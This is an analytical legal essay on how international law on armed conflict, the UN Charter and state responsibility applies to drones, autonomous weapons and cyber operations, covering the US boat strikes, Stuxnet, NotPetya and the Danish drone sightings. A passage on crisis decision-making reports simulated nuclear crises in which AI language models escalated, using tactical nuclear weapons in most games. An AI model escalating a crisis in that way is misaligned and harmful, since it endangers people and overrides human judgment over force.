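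The government has answered these objections mostly with assertions. The Pentagon says its operations follow the law of armed conflict. Its detailed reasoning is in a Justice Department opinion that the government has kept secret, citing national security. In September 2026 a federal judge found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" and ordered the government to give it to the court for review, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). The ACLU is one of the groups suing for the opinion's release.

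A later opinion on the capture of Maduro, which the government did release, partly shows the theory. As quoted by Just Security, it holds that the law of armed conflict allows the death of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". The reasoning is presumably that drug money pays for the cartels' war. This argument concerns who may be targeted once a conflict exists, so it cannot show that one does. Even in an armed conflict, it would probably fail. A group of experts convened by the ICRC agreed that a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port is not taking a direct part in hostilities, and a man moving cocaine for sale is further from the fighting.

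On the available facts, there is no armed conflict between the United States and the cartels. According to the case report, international lawyers outside the administration overwhelmingly take this view. The secret opinion could contain a better argument that one exists, but that argument would need facts about attacks on the United States that nobody has made public.

### Armed conflict without "hostilities"

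The administration said publicly that it was in an armed conflict but told Congress that it was not in "hostilities". Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. The White House reported the first boat strike on September 4, 2025, so the 60 days ended in early November. By then the campaign had killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. Roughly 180 more have died since.

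The argument depends on the use of drones. A senior official told reporters that the Resolution applies only to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. Uncrewed aircraft carried out most of the strikes, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to threaten any American. On this view, the strikes were not hostilities because only the boats' crews were in danger.

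The Obama administration had made a related argument in 2011, when its part in the NATO air campaign in Libya passed the 60-day mark. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, defended it before a Senate committee. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, relied on a 1975 letter to Congress in which government lawyers described hostilities as active "exchanges of fire" between American and opposing units. He said that four features of the Libyan operation, taken together, kept it outside the 60-day rule:

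- The mission was limited, with US forces in a supporting role under a Security Council resolution.
- US forces had little exposure to harm.
- The risk of escalation was low.
- The military means were limited.

The boat campaign lacks at least the first of these features, since the United States runs it alone and without Security Council authorization. As far as its argument is publicly known, the Trump administration relies only on the second. Even the broader Libyan argument met strong opposition, including from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In 2025 the head of that office presented the narrower argument to lawmakers.

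The statute's history weakens both administrations' arguments. A 1973 House committee report explains that the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader. If so, it makes little sense to claim that an armed conflict can exist without hostilities. Koh answered that the report never made clear what either term meant. Presidents of both parties have also reported strikes that put few or no Americans at risk, such as the cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017.

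The US government accepted that it was in an armed conflict in Libya but denied that it was in "hostilities". These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because "armed conflict" is a term in international law and "hostilities" is a term in an American statute. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, told senators that the international concept had not generally decided the domestic question. But the combination is convenient, because claiming armed conflict loosens the rules on killing and denying hostilities removes the statute's deadline.

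If danger to American personnel is the test, the statute restrains a president less as the military relies more on machines, and a fully uncrewed force could fight indefinitely without Congress. This applies to remotely piloted weapons as well as autonomous ones, because the operators of both can be far from danger. The drones in the boat campaign are remotely piloted, as far as is publicly known. This gap in American law does not affect which international rules apply.

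### Why governments now declare armed conflicts

In 1949 governments worried about having to admit that they were in an armed conflict with rebels, whereas in the boat strikes a government insists that it is in an armed conflict. Radin and Coats noticed this change a decade ago and explained it by two developments in the law. States came to accept that many of the rules on the conduct of hostilities, which allow attacks on members of the enemy group, also apply in non-international conflicts. Meanwhile, human rights law grew and placed tighter limits on what a state may do in peacetime. States therefore began to see the armed-conflict label as giving them more freedom, and the United States used it for its worldwide campaign against al-Qaeda. The people who once wanted a low threshold for humanitarian reasons have also moved away from that position, because human rights law now often protects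 people better than the law of armed conflict does.

The old worry about legitimacy also has less force when the enemy is a drug gang, which few people would mistake for a future government. Just Security's analysis suggests that the administration claimed an armed conflict so that it could target people based on their status rather than their conduct. The raid on Caracas supports the idea that governments choose labels for their usefulness, since Washington described that attack on another state as law enforcement but the killing of suspected criminals at sea as armed conflict.

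### The vessel

In operation (b), an armed uncrewed boat on patrol against smugglers sinks a speedboat because its speed, heading and hull match a profile. This is not a non-international armed conflict. One burst of fire at people who did not shoot is far from a protracted campaign, and nothing about the crew suggests an organized armed group. The software checked only the boat's speed, heading and hull, which do not show whether the people aboard have commanders.

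Whether the crew works for a large cartel matters only if that cartel is organized to fight and is already fighting the state that owns the patrol boat. Repeating the operation makes no difference either, because the violence would still be one-sided even if a fleet of such boats sank seventy speedboats in a week. Premise 1 of the gap argument is easier to defend here than between states, because even a very deadly campaign against a group can fall outside armed conflict.

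The answer could change if the smugglers armed their boats, fought back under a common command and kept fighting for months. The software's first shots might then have helped start an armed conflict that no person decided to begin. Until then, the state that sent the patrol boat cannot rely on wartime rules to justify the deaths.

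## Uses of force and armed attacks under the UN Charter

Two articles of the UN Charter govern whether a state may use force against another and whether the victim may respond with force. Article 2(4) forbids "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also use force with the authorization of the Security Council or the consent of the state where it acts.

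The Charter's thresholds, use of force and armed attack, differ from the threshold of armed conflict because they serve different purposes. The threshold of armed conflict between states is low because crossing it triggers protections for captives and civilians, while the threshold of armed attack is higher because crossing it lets the victim state send forces into another country.

An operation can therefore cross one legal threshold without crossing another. If two border patrols exchange fire for a minute, the ICRC would consider it an armed conflict, but most governments would not call it an armed attack. Conversely, a state that arms and trains rebels in a neighboring country uses force against that country, according to the International Court of Justice. In the ICRC's view, that alone does not create an armed conflict between the two states, because the sponsor must also help plan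 the rebels' operations.

### Scale and effects

The usual test for an armed attack comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for attacking its ports and backing the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels were allegedly getting weapons from Nicaragua. The court distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. Sending armed bands across a border is an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would have made it more than a "mere frontier incident" had regular troops carried it out. Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, so the American defense failed. By twelve votes to three, the court also found that the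 United States had broken the ban on intervention by training, arming and financing the contras.

The judges gave no figures for scale or effects. The African Union's 55 member states offered some guidance in 2024, which *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) quotes in its survey of government positions. Under that guidance, scale covers an attack's duration, targets and weapons, and effects are the extent of the damage.

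Under this test, some acts are illegal uses of force but not armed attacks. The victim of such an act may protest, expel diplomats or take countermeasures, but it may not bomb the base from which the force came.

The United States holds that the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force, so it recognizes no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier, since no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. A good argument for it is that forbidding forcible replies to minor uses of force rewards an attacker who keeps each one minor. The opposing argument is that border incidents are common, and if each one justified a forcible reply, either government could turn a skirmish into a war and have a legal case for doing so. American lawyers answer that any reply must still be necessary and proportionate.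 That answer relies heavily on two conditions that the government claiming self-defense is the first to judge.

### Adding up small acts

Some lawyers and governments think a series of small attacks can together amount to one armed attack. The Tallinn Manual experts accept this if the incidents are related, come from the same attacker or from attackers acting together, and together have the required scale and effects. France and Singapore agree. NATO said in 2023 that a "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the level of an armed attack.

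These statements all concern cyber operations, and the International Court of Justice has been more reserved about adding up physical incidents. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it found that a series of incidents at sea did not amount to an armed attack on the United States even when taken together, though it did not reject the method itself. The worry is that the state adding up the incidents also chooses the period, so it can use old grievances to make a minor new incident look grave.

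A state could exploit these rules with cheap drones. Suppose it sends three over a neighbor's border several nights a week for a year. Most carry nothing and fly home. About once a month, one dives into a warehouse or substation and starts a fire, and in the autumn one kills a night watchman.

- **On an ordinary night,** the drones violate the neighbor's sovereignty but use no force. The neighbor may shoot them down over its own territory. It has no right of self-defense against the sender, even on the American view.
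- **On the night of a fire,** the sender has probably used force. On the American view the neighbor may now strike the launch site, if nothing less would stop the attacks. On the majority view it may not.
- **Over the whole year,** a dozen fires and a death might add up to an armed attack. The harmless flights don't help the neighbor's case, because however many there are, their effects add up to nothing.

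The sender can space out the fires, call them navigation failures, or stop for a month after the watchman's death so that any reply looks like revenge. The harmless flights also hide the harmful ones, because all of them look the same on radar until one dives.

The harmless part of this example already happens. According to 9DASHLINE's *Grey-zone drones*, Japan scrambled aircraft in response to drones near its airspace as often in 2024 as in all previous years combined. In 2023 its defense ministry decided that the military may fire at drones even outside self-defense and emergencies, and this became government policy in June 2025. In Europe, NATO members typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* recounts that when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, the alliance intercepted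 them but did not fire. Governments seem more willing to shoot when there is no pilot, so shooting down a drone is a weaker sign of a serious dispute than shooting down a crewed aircraft.

### Stuxnet and cyberattacks without physical damage

UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter applies to cyber operations. States mostly judge such operations by their consequences. Harold Koh, the lawyer who defended the Libya campaign, said in 2012 that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would. Israel gives the example of a hack that makes trains collide, and New Zealand gives the example of one that disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor.

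The best-known real case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel reportedly developed. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and damaged about 1,000 of them. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) treats Stuxnet as an autonomous tool. The plant's computers had no outside connection, so the developers had to write every step into the code in advance. The software then spread, found the right machines and sabotaged them without further instructions.

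The Tallinn Manual experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but split on whether it was also an armed attack. Many lawyers would call a missile strike that destroyed a thousand centrifuges an armed attack, and the effects test is supposed to ignore the choice of weapon. But the centrifuges broke down gradually and nobody was hurt, which looks more like sabotage than the gravest form of force. The United States recognizes a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force. On that view, if Stuxnet was an illegal use of force, it gave Iran a right of self-defense, which is awkward for the United States because it reportedly helped build Stuxnet.

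Autonomy does not change whether an operation counts as a use of force or an armed attack. Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is given only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and works out the steps itself. If it did the same damage as the original, it would be classified the same way, though its makers would find it harder to predict what else it might do.

Opinion is more divided on operations that stop systems from working but break nothing. The Tallinn Manual lists factors states are likely to weigh in deciding whether an operation is a use of force, including how severe, immediate and direct its effects are, how deeply it intrudes, and whether the military is involved. Only severity can be decisive by itself. The table shows some of the positions Schmitt and Pakkam had collected by 2024.

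| State | Can it be a use of force? | Can it be an armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, depending on the attacker, the target, the intrusion and the effects | Yes, if the economic damage is considerable, but usually not if the effects are limited or reversible |
| Norway | Possibly, for example sabotage of the banking system with widespread economic effects | Possibly, if it severely disables critical infrastructure |
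| Singapore | Yes, since every armed attack is also a use of force | Yes, for a long outage of its critical infrastructure |
| Netherlands | Cannot be ruled out if the financial or economic harm is very serious | No international consensus |

France is the only state surveyed to say unambiguously that economic harm alone can be an armed attack, though none of the others has ruled it out. The idea is hard to reconcile with the Charter's history, because its drafters did not regard economic pressure as force. A government that wrecks a neighbor's banks through sanctions would not be using force, but on Norway's view it might be if it did the same damage with malware. Intrusion probably best explains the difference, since malware enters another country's systems while sanctions withhold business from it.

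### Conditions on self-defense, and whether software can meet them

A state under armed attack may use force only if its response meets three conditions:

- **Necessity** means that nothing short of force would stop or prevent the attack.
- **Proportionality** limits the force to what the defense requires. The reply does not have to match the attack in kind, so a state may answer a cyberattack with missiles.
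- **Immediacy** means that the reply comes soon enough to be defense and not punishment.

Many states also accept that a state may lawfully use force to defend itself against an imminent attack. The classic standard comes from an 1842 letter by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who required a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Australia and most of the Tallinn experts prefer a looser standard, under which a state may act once the attacker is clearly committed and the victim would lose its last chance of an effective defense by waiting. The African Union calls the question controversial and leans toward a strict reading of Article 51.

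Haataja tests automated self-defense on an imaginary program called Chaos, which protects the networks of state A. Hackers working for state B attack, and blocking their traffic fails. Chaos then traces the attack and disables computers in state B. If the damage amounts to force, state A can justify it as self-defense only if four things are true:

1. State B is legally responsible for the attack.
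2. The attack's scale and effects make it an armed attack.
3. Neither passive defenses nor any peaceful means would have stopped it.
4. Chaos did no more damage than the defense required.

Haataja thinks programmers could build some of the technical checks into the software. But whether an attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack is partly a political judgment, which software is poorly suited to make. If Chaos did get all four points right, the response could still be lawful, because the Charter does not require a human to make the decision.

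A program that strikes back within a second easily meets the immediacy requirement for self-defense, but necessity is more difficult to show because the program leaves no time for diplomacy and often could have cut the connection instead. In Haataja's harder example, a dormant backdoor would let state B shut down state A's power grid. State A would have trouble showing that it needed to use force, because it could delete the malware. The same would be true of the port agent in operation (c), as long as the port's engineers can remove it.

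Automation is easier to justify when the response hits only the incoming weapon. When a ship's gun shoots down a missile seconds before impact, there is no realistic alternative, and only the missile is destroyed. Justification is harder when software is allowed to strike a launch site, and harder still when it has to identify which country is behind the launch. The Charter therefore limits autonomy indirectly, by making some automated responses hard to justify. Premise 2 of the gap argument is too strong to that extent, but the limit falls on the state defending itself, because a state that sends a swarm over the border does not have to show that doing so was necessary.

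There is also some evidence that AI systems handle crises badly. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulated nuclear crises between three leading AI models. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games, and that tactical nuclear weapons were used in the same share. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers with AI players, and concludes that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Both studies tested language models in invented crises, so they provide little evidence about defensive software with a narrow task. They are still a reason not to give a general-purpose model the decision that Haataja describes.

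### When nobody is on board

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, and the United States said it was over international waters. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes on three sites, then called them off. He wrote the next day that a general had predicted 150 deaths, and that this was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States instead carried out a cyberattack that, according to American officials, reduced Iran's ability to target oil tankers. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) attributes the restraint mainly to the fact that the aircraft was a drone. Trump told reporters, "We had nobody in the drone", and said a crew would have made a big difference.

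If Iran's account of the aircraft's location was right, it was policing its own airspace, as Poland did in 2025, but if the American account was right, it used force. The loss of one uncrewed aircraft would hardly be an armed attack under the Nicaragua test, but on the American view it could be one. Trump compared the expected deaths with the loss of the aircraft, whereas the legal test of proportionality compares the reply with what self-defense requires. The planned strikes had a more basic legal problem. The shooting was over, so they could have been necessary only if Washington expected more attacks.

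Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has studied whether this kind of restraint is typical. His *Wargame of Drones* (2022) begins with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

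Two incidents can differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams of three to five, each playing US military planners. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over a US ally. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned each team one of two otherwise identical versions, in which the plane was either a Predator drone or a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

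None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams chose diplomatic protests, a show of force, fighter escorts for later flights or a threat of sanctions. Members of one team agreed they were "not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams joked about the loss, with one officer asking where to bury the survivors. They also worried about looking weak, so their restraint did not come from indifference.

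Seven games is a small sample. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. The games also can't separate the effect of a crewed aircraft from the effect of four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who rated their preferred response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued rather than killed.

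All the officers were American, and none had to answer to voters as an elected leader would. Each scenario involved only one shootdown. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could lead to a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. Another of the wargames suggested that leaders are more willing to shoot down drones when they expect no retaliation.

Later research has broadly supported the finding. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) extends it with further wargames, surveys and historical cases. According to MIT News, the book argues that drones make states willing to use force in more situations, though the resulting clashes usually stay small. It also warns of a "moral hazard", since leaders who see drones as cheap may start more confrontations.

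MIT Better World's *Of Arms and Algorithms* describes another experiment, in which security experts were more likely to favor retaliation when a rival's AI error killed their troops than when a human analyst's error did. Lin-Greenberg suspects they resented the rival for leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine. So a state may react mildly to losing an autonomous drone, but more harshly than usual if a rival's autonomous drone kills somebody by mistake.

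The side that shoots down a drone may also escalate. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* reports that in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and then struck 12 targets in Syria. One of the crewed Israeli jets crashed on the way back. This case doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's experiments, which concern the owner of the lost aircraft, but it shows that a drone can start a serious exchange. Critics cited by the Hoover Institution point to the drone incursions between India and Pakistan and add that constant surveillance makes it harder to back down quietly.

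### The swarm and the Charter

The swarm in operation (a) is almost certainly not a use of force under the Charter, because it harms nobody and damages or disables nothing. It is therefore not an armed attack, even under the American view, which requires illegal force. The neighbor may shoot the drones down over its own territory but may not strike their launch site.

Repeating the flight every night for a year would not change this, for the same reason that repeating the harmless flights in the earlier example made no difference. The purpose of the flight might matter more. A map of transformers is useful for sabotage, and if the sender had threatened to cut the neighbor's electricity, the flights could be part of a threat of force, which Article 2(4) also forbids. To strike first lawfully, though, the neighbor would need much stronger evidence than photographs of power stations. It would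 need evidence that the sender was clearly committed to an attack and that this was the last chance to stop it.

These answers are the same whether a person or software steers the drones. Articles 2(4) and 51, like the ban on entering foreign airspace, give the sender no reason to keep a person in charge, except that software might do something that crosses a threshold. If a drone meant only to photograph a transformer crashed into it and blacked out a city, the neighbor would have a much stronger claim that the sender had used force.

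## Acts that a state did not intend or does not admit

A drone or program that chooses its own targets can hit something its users never meant to hit. In an example from Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), State A sends an armed drone over State B to kill a member of a terrorist group, but the drone's face recognition fails and it kills a civilian instead. If the drone is flying near a border, the civilian may be in State C, which had nothing to do with the operation. The strike would then raise the questions of whether State A broke the ban on force in Article 2(4) and whether States A and C are now in an armed conflict.

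Recognition software tends to fail in surroundings that differ from its training data, and enemies can deliberately make it fail. Buchan mentions stickers that make the software mistake a civilian building for a military one.

### Whether force has to be intentional

Article 2(4) doesn't mention intent. Most scholars who have written about it still think that only intentional force counts, but they can mean different things by that:

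- **Specific intent:** the state meant to hit this particular target.
- **Hostile intent:** the state meant to use force against this country, even if it hit the wrong target there.
- **General intent:** the state meant to use force against somebody, wherever the blow landed.

Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, rejects all three views. He argues for objective responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the forcible effects it causes, whether or not it was at fault. He limits this to effects that a reasonable state would have foreseen. The table shows when there is a breach under each view.

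| What happens | Specific intent | Hostile intent | General intent | Objective responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A attacks State B but hits the wrong target there | No | Yes | Yes | If foreseeable |
| State A attacks State B but hits State C | No | No | Yes | If foreseeable |
| State A only spies on State B, but its software wrecks computers there | No | No | No | If foreseeable |

Among scholars, the view that a use of force requires hostile intent has the most support. One argument for it is that in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, the forerunner of Article 2(4), states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and pursuing a policy requires intent. A second argument starts from the rule against intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another. Force is the clearest form of intervention, and the legal scholar Christian Henderson calls unintentional coercion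 "something of a misnomer". Others point out that Article 2(4) bans threats together with force, and a threat plainly requires intent.

Buchan answers that the Charter bans more than the Pact did, that a use of force need not coerce anyone, and that two bans in one sentence can have different conditions. These replies are fair, but they show only that intent might not be required, so the dispute depends on how states have reacted to mistakes.

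In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had an outdated map. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law but did not expressly cite the ban on force. Those who think a use of force requires hostile intent say this is because the United States was not trying to attack China. Buchan points to the rest of the Security Council debate, in which China said the United States had "attacked" the embassy and had broken international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said the bombing violated the UN Charter. Buchan thinks these states meant the ban on force in Article 2(4) but concedes that none of them cited it. China's words also fit a complaint about sovereignty alone.

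In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter jet. Iran told the International Court of Justice that the act was deliberate, and that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and just as unlawful. Iran's argument suggests that negligence is enough, which is a weaker claim than Buchan's. The two countries settled in 1996, so the court never ruled.

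Cameroon sued Nigeria in 1994 over the Bakassi peninsula, where Nigeria had stationed troops. Nigeria said it had acted on an "honest belief" that the land was its own, or at worst had made a reasonable mistake. The court gave the peninsula to Cameroon in 2002 but found it unnecessary to decide whether Nigeria had broken Article 2(4).

The most helpful evidence for objective responsibility comes from government statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand count "intended or reasonably expected" effects, and the "or" would be pointless if intent were always necessary. The African Union refers to "expected" effects. According to Buchan, no government has made intent a requirement in these statements, although the United States listed it as one factor in 2012. But the statements concern cyber operations, and most of them don't address whether intent is required.

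He also argues that requiring intent would let a state use force through a badly understood machine and escape responsibility because it had not meant the result, and that victims would have to prove what a foreign government was thinking. I find this argument more persuasive than the precedents, which leave the matter open.

On this view, the border drone case depends on foreseeability and gravity. Buchan thinks Article 2(4) covers only force of some seriousness, while other scholars think any amount counts, so one death in State C is borderline. The death is even less likely to count as an armed attack. When the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defense in the 2003 oil platforms case, it noted that nobody had shown that Iran laid its mines with the specific intention of harming American ships.

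### What a state should have foreseen

If responsibility does not require intent, causation has to limit it. Buchan divides causation into two steps. A state is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, which is nearly always true of a state that launched the machine. The exception is harm with several sufficient causes. If three states separately hack the same network and each attack alone would have disabled it, none of them counts as a factual cause under this test.

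The second step, legal causation, excludes harm that is too remote. Norway looks at how directly the harm followed, and the United States at whether the operation "proximately" resulted in it. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the harm in the ordinary course of events. This differs from negligence because careful precautions are no excuse if the harm was still foreseeable. For example:

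- A surveillance drone crashes onto a village in a storm. The sender is responsible if the storm was in the forecast, but not if it was a freak event.
- Someone hacks an armed drone and turns it on civilians. The sender is responsible if it should have known that the drone was easy to hack, but not if the drone was secure by any reasonable standard.
- A technician accidentally carries a computer virus out of the isolated network where a state had planted it, and it does damage abroad. The sender is responsible even if it tried to contain the virus, because viruses are known to escape.

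In Buchan's view, almost any result is foreseeable to a state that has not tested its system well enough to predict how the system will behave. He would hold a state responsible if its spying program deleted data or shut down a network on its own, because the state should not have released software whose behavior it could not predict with reasonable confidence. The port agent in operation (c) could also act on its own, by stopping the cranes without an order. This reasoning comes close to the strict liability he says he wants to avoid, since a state that can predict little about its software would be responsible for nearly everything the software does.

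Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, takes much the same position and adds that tricks such as feeding a system false training data are now well documented. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation would therefore free the deploying state from responsibility. In 2026, for example, drones strayed into Latvia and Estonia, probably because of Russian jamming. After the first few cases, both the state launching the drones and the state jamming them could expect more to go astray. If a drone then killed somebody in Latvia, both states might be responsible.

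NotPetya, malware from 2017, is the best-known example of an operation that spread far beyond its target. Hackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it copied itself from one network to the next. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck, and also reached companies in Russia. Estimates of the damage run to about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

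If the attribution is right, Russia aimed at Ukraine, so under the hostile-intent view it did not use force against Denmark or the United States. Under the foreseeability test, the malware's spread abroad counts against Russia, because the program copied itself automatically and many foreign companies used the Ukrainian tax software. Whether the damage amounted to force is a separate question, and the governments that blamed Russia did not publicly say that it did.

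Whether a breach of Article 2(4) requires hostile intent affects premise 2 of the gap argument, that general peacetime law does not limit autonomy. If intent is necessary, the premise is largely true of Article 2(4), and a state even benefits from leaving decisions to a machine. If foreseeability is enough, the state has a legal reason to test its systems and limit where they can go.

### Mistakes and the start of an armed conflict

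When deciding whether an armed conflict has begun, the ICRC does not count mistaken force. It also does not count acts that individuals commit beyond their authority, unless their state endorses them. The state may still be responsible for the harm. On this view, State A's drone did not start a conflict with State C. It did start one with State B, where State A meant to use force, unless State B had agreed to the operation.

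*International and Non-International Armed Conflicts* disputes the exclusion, arguing that some past wars may well have begun with a mistake or an unauthorized act. It also questions whose endorsement would matter when regular armed forces clearly did the shooting.

Autonomous weapons make the endorsement test harder to apply. A government can disown a soldier who fires across a border against orders. But when a drone picks the wrong person on a flight the government approved, nobody has disobeyed, and only the result is unwelcome. The government might apologize, or it might say nothing for a month. Classification is supposed to depend on facts, so it would be odd if it depended on what the government says afterward.

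The exclusion still makes sense for a single error, since treating the error as armed conflict would make soldiers on both sides lawful targets over an accident. But the exclusion also extends premise 1 to more cases, because the more of an autonomous system's harm results from error, the more falls outside armed conflict.

### Whose act it is

The rules on attribution determine which acts count as acts of a state. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in its Articles on State Responsibility. Courts widely follow the Articles, although they are not a treaty.

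- **State organs.** Whatever soldiers, police, coast guards or spies do in their official role is an act of the state.
- **Private bodies with official powers.** Their acts count when they use those powers, as when a company runs border checks for a government.
- **Acts beyond orders.** The state answers for these too, if the person was acting in an official role.
- **Proxies.** The acts of a private group count only if the state instructs the group or directs or controls the conduct in question.

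Most disputes concern proxies. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required a state to have "effective control" of the operations in which a group committed abuses before the state could be held responsible for them. The United States was therefore not responsible for the abuses of the contras it supported, because nobody had shown that it controlled those operations. In 1999 the appeal judges in the Tadić case preferred "overall control", which requires only that the state help organize and plan the group's military activity. The International Court of Justice kept its own test for responsibility in 2007 but accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying conflicts. So a state can be in an armed conflict through a militia without being responsible for everything the militia does.

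Lawyers treat a machine as equipment, not as an organ or proxy of the state, because it has no legal personality. The relevant act is therefore the decision by officials to use it. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) describes a state's responsibility for its wrongful acts as settled when those acts involve AI. Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI can make it hard to blame an individual but raises no unique problems for the responsibility of states. This seems right. A general's claim that the software chose the target does not give the state a defense, though the state may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

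Autonomy could even make a state responsible for more of what its proxies do. Suppose a state gives a militia fifty drones with target profiles that the state's engineers wrote. The state has then made part of the choice of targets, which a supplier of rifles would leave to the militia. A court might still not find effective control, because the militia would decide when and where to launch, but the case for finding it would be stronger than if the state had supplied rifles.

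### Drones that nobody claimed

Attribution also requires evidence. On September 22, 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours after reports of drones. In the following days, similar reports interrupted operations at other Danish airports and at the air force's main fighter base. Police said the drones seemed to come from "a capable operator" (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by 'capable operator', Danish police say*, 2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident "the most serious attack" on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025). She did not name a culprit, and Russia denied involvement.

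Copenhagen police interviewed witnesses, watched video, and checked air and ship traffic data (B.T., *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning*, 2026). After nine months they closed the case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at Copenhagen Airport (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026). By then, eight of Denmark's twelve police districts had finished their investigations, and none of the eight could say with certainty that illegal drones had flown (B.T., *Medie*, 2026).

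The military reached a firmer conclusion about its own sites. The Danish Defence Command's evaluation, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (Forsvarskommandoen, 2026), covers nearly 200 reports from two weeks and finds, based on soldiers' accounts and technical information, that several involved drones. At one air base, reports of drones came in for about six hours. Soldiers tried jamming and once fired a shotgun, but searchers found no wreckage. At a training area, soldiers fired 43 rifle shots at an object that witnesses estimated was 150 to 200 meters up.

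The same evaluation gives reasons for caution. Until September 29, staff filed even unchecked sightings under the heading "drone incident." Reports rose as the military sent out more soldiers to watch the sky, and nobody knew how many drones normally flew over the bases. The defense minister told parliament that people had probably mistaken small planes and light from wind turbine blades for drones, according to Folketinget's *Samråd O om hændelsen med droneaktivitet i Københavns Lufthavn* (2025).

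Even when there is a drone, the law that applies depends on who owns it. Only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so Forsvarskommandoen treats an unauthorized drone of unknown origin as an ordinary offense and a matter for the police. An operation that nobody can attribute therefore falls under domestic criminal law by default, and the international rules on force and sovereignty cannot be applied to any state.

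International law has no single standard of proof, but courts require strong evidence. In the oil platforms case, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that damaged an American frigate. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of other Iranian mines, evidence the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Governments may act on less, but a government that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law itself.

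### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

A victim does not always have to prove who launched an attack. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court ruled that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts against the rights of other states.

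Mines count as autonomous weapons, so the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment was a peacetime ruling on autonomous weapons that nobody admitted laying. Because Albania alone controlled its territory, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference to prove its case.

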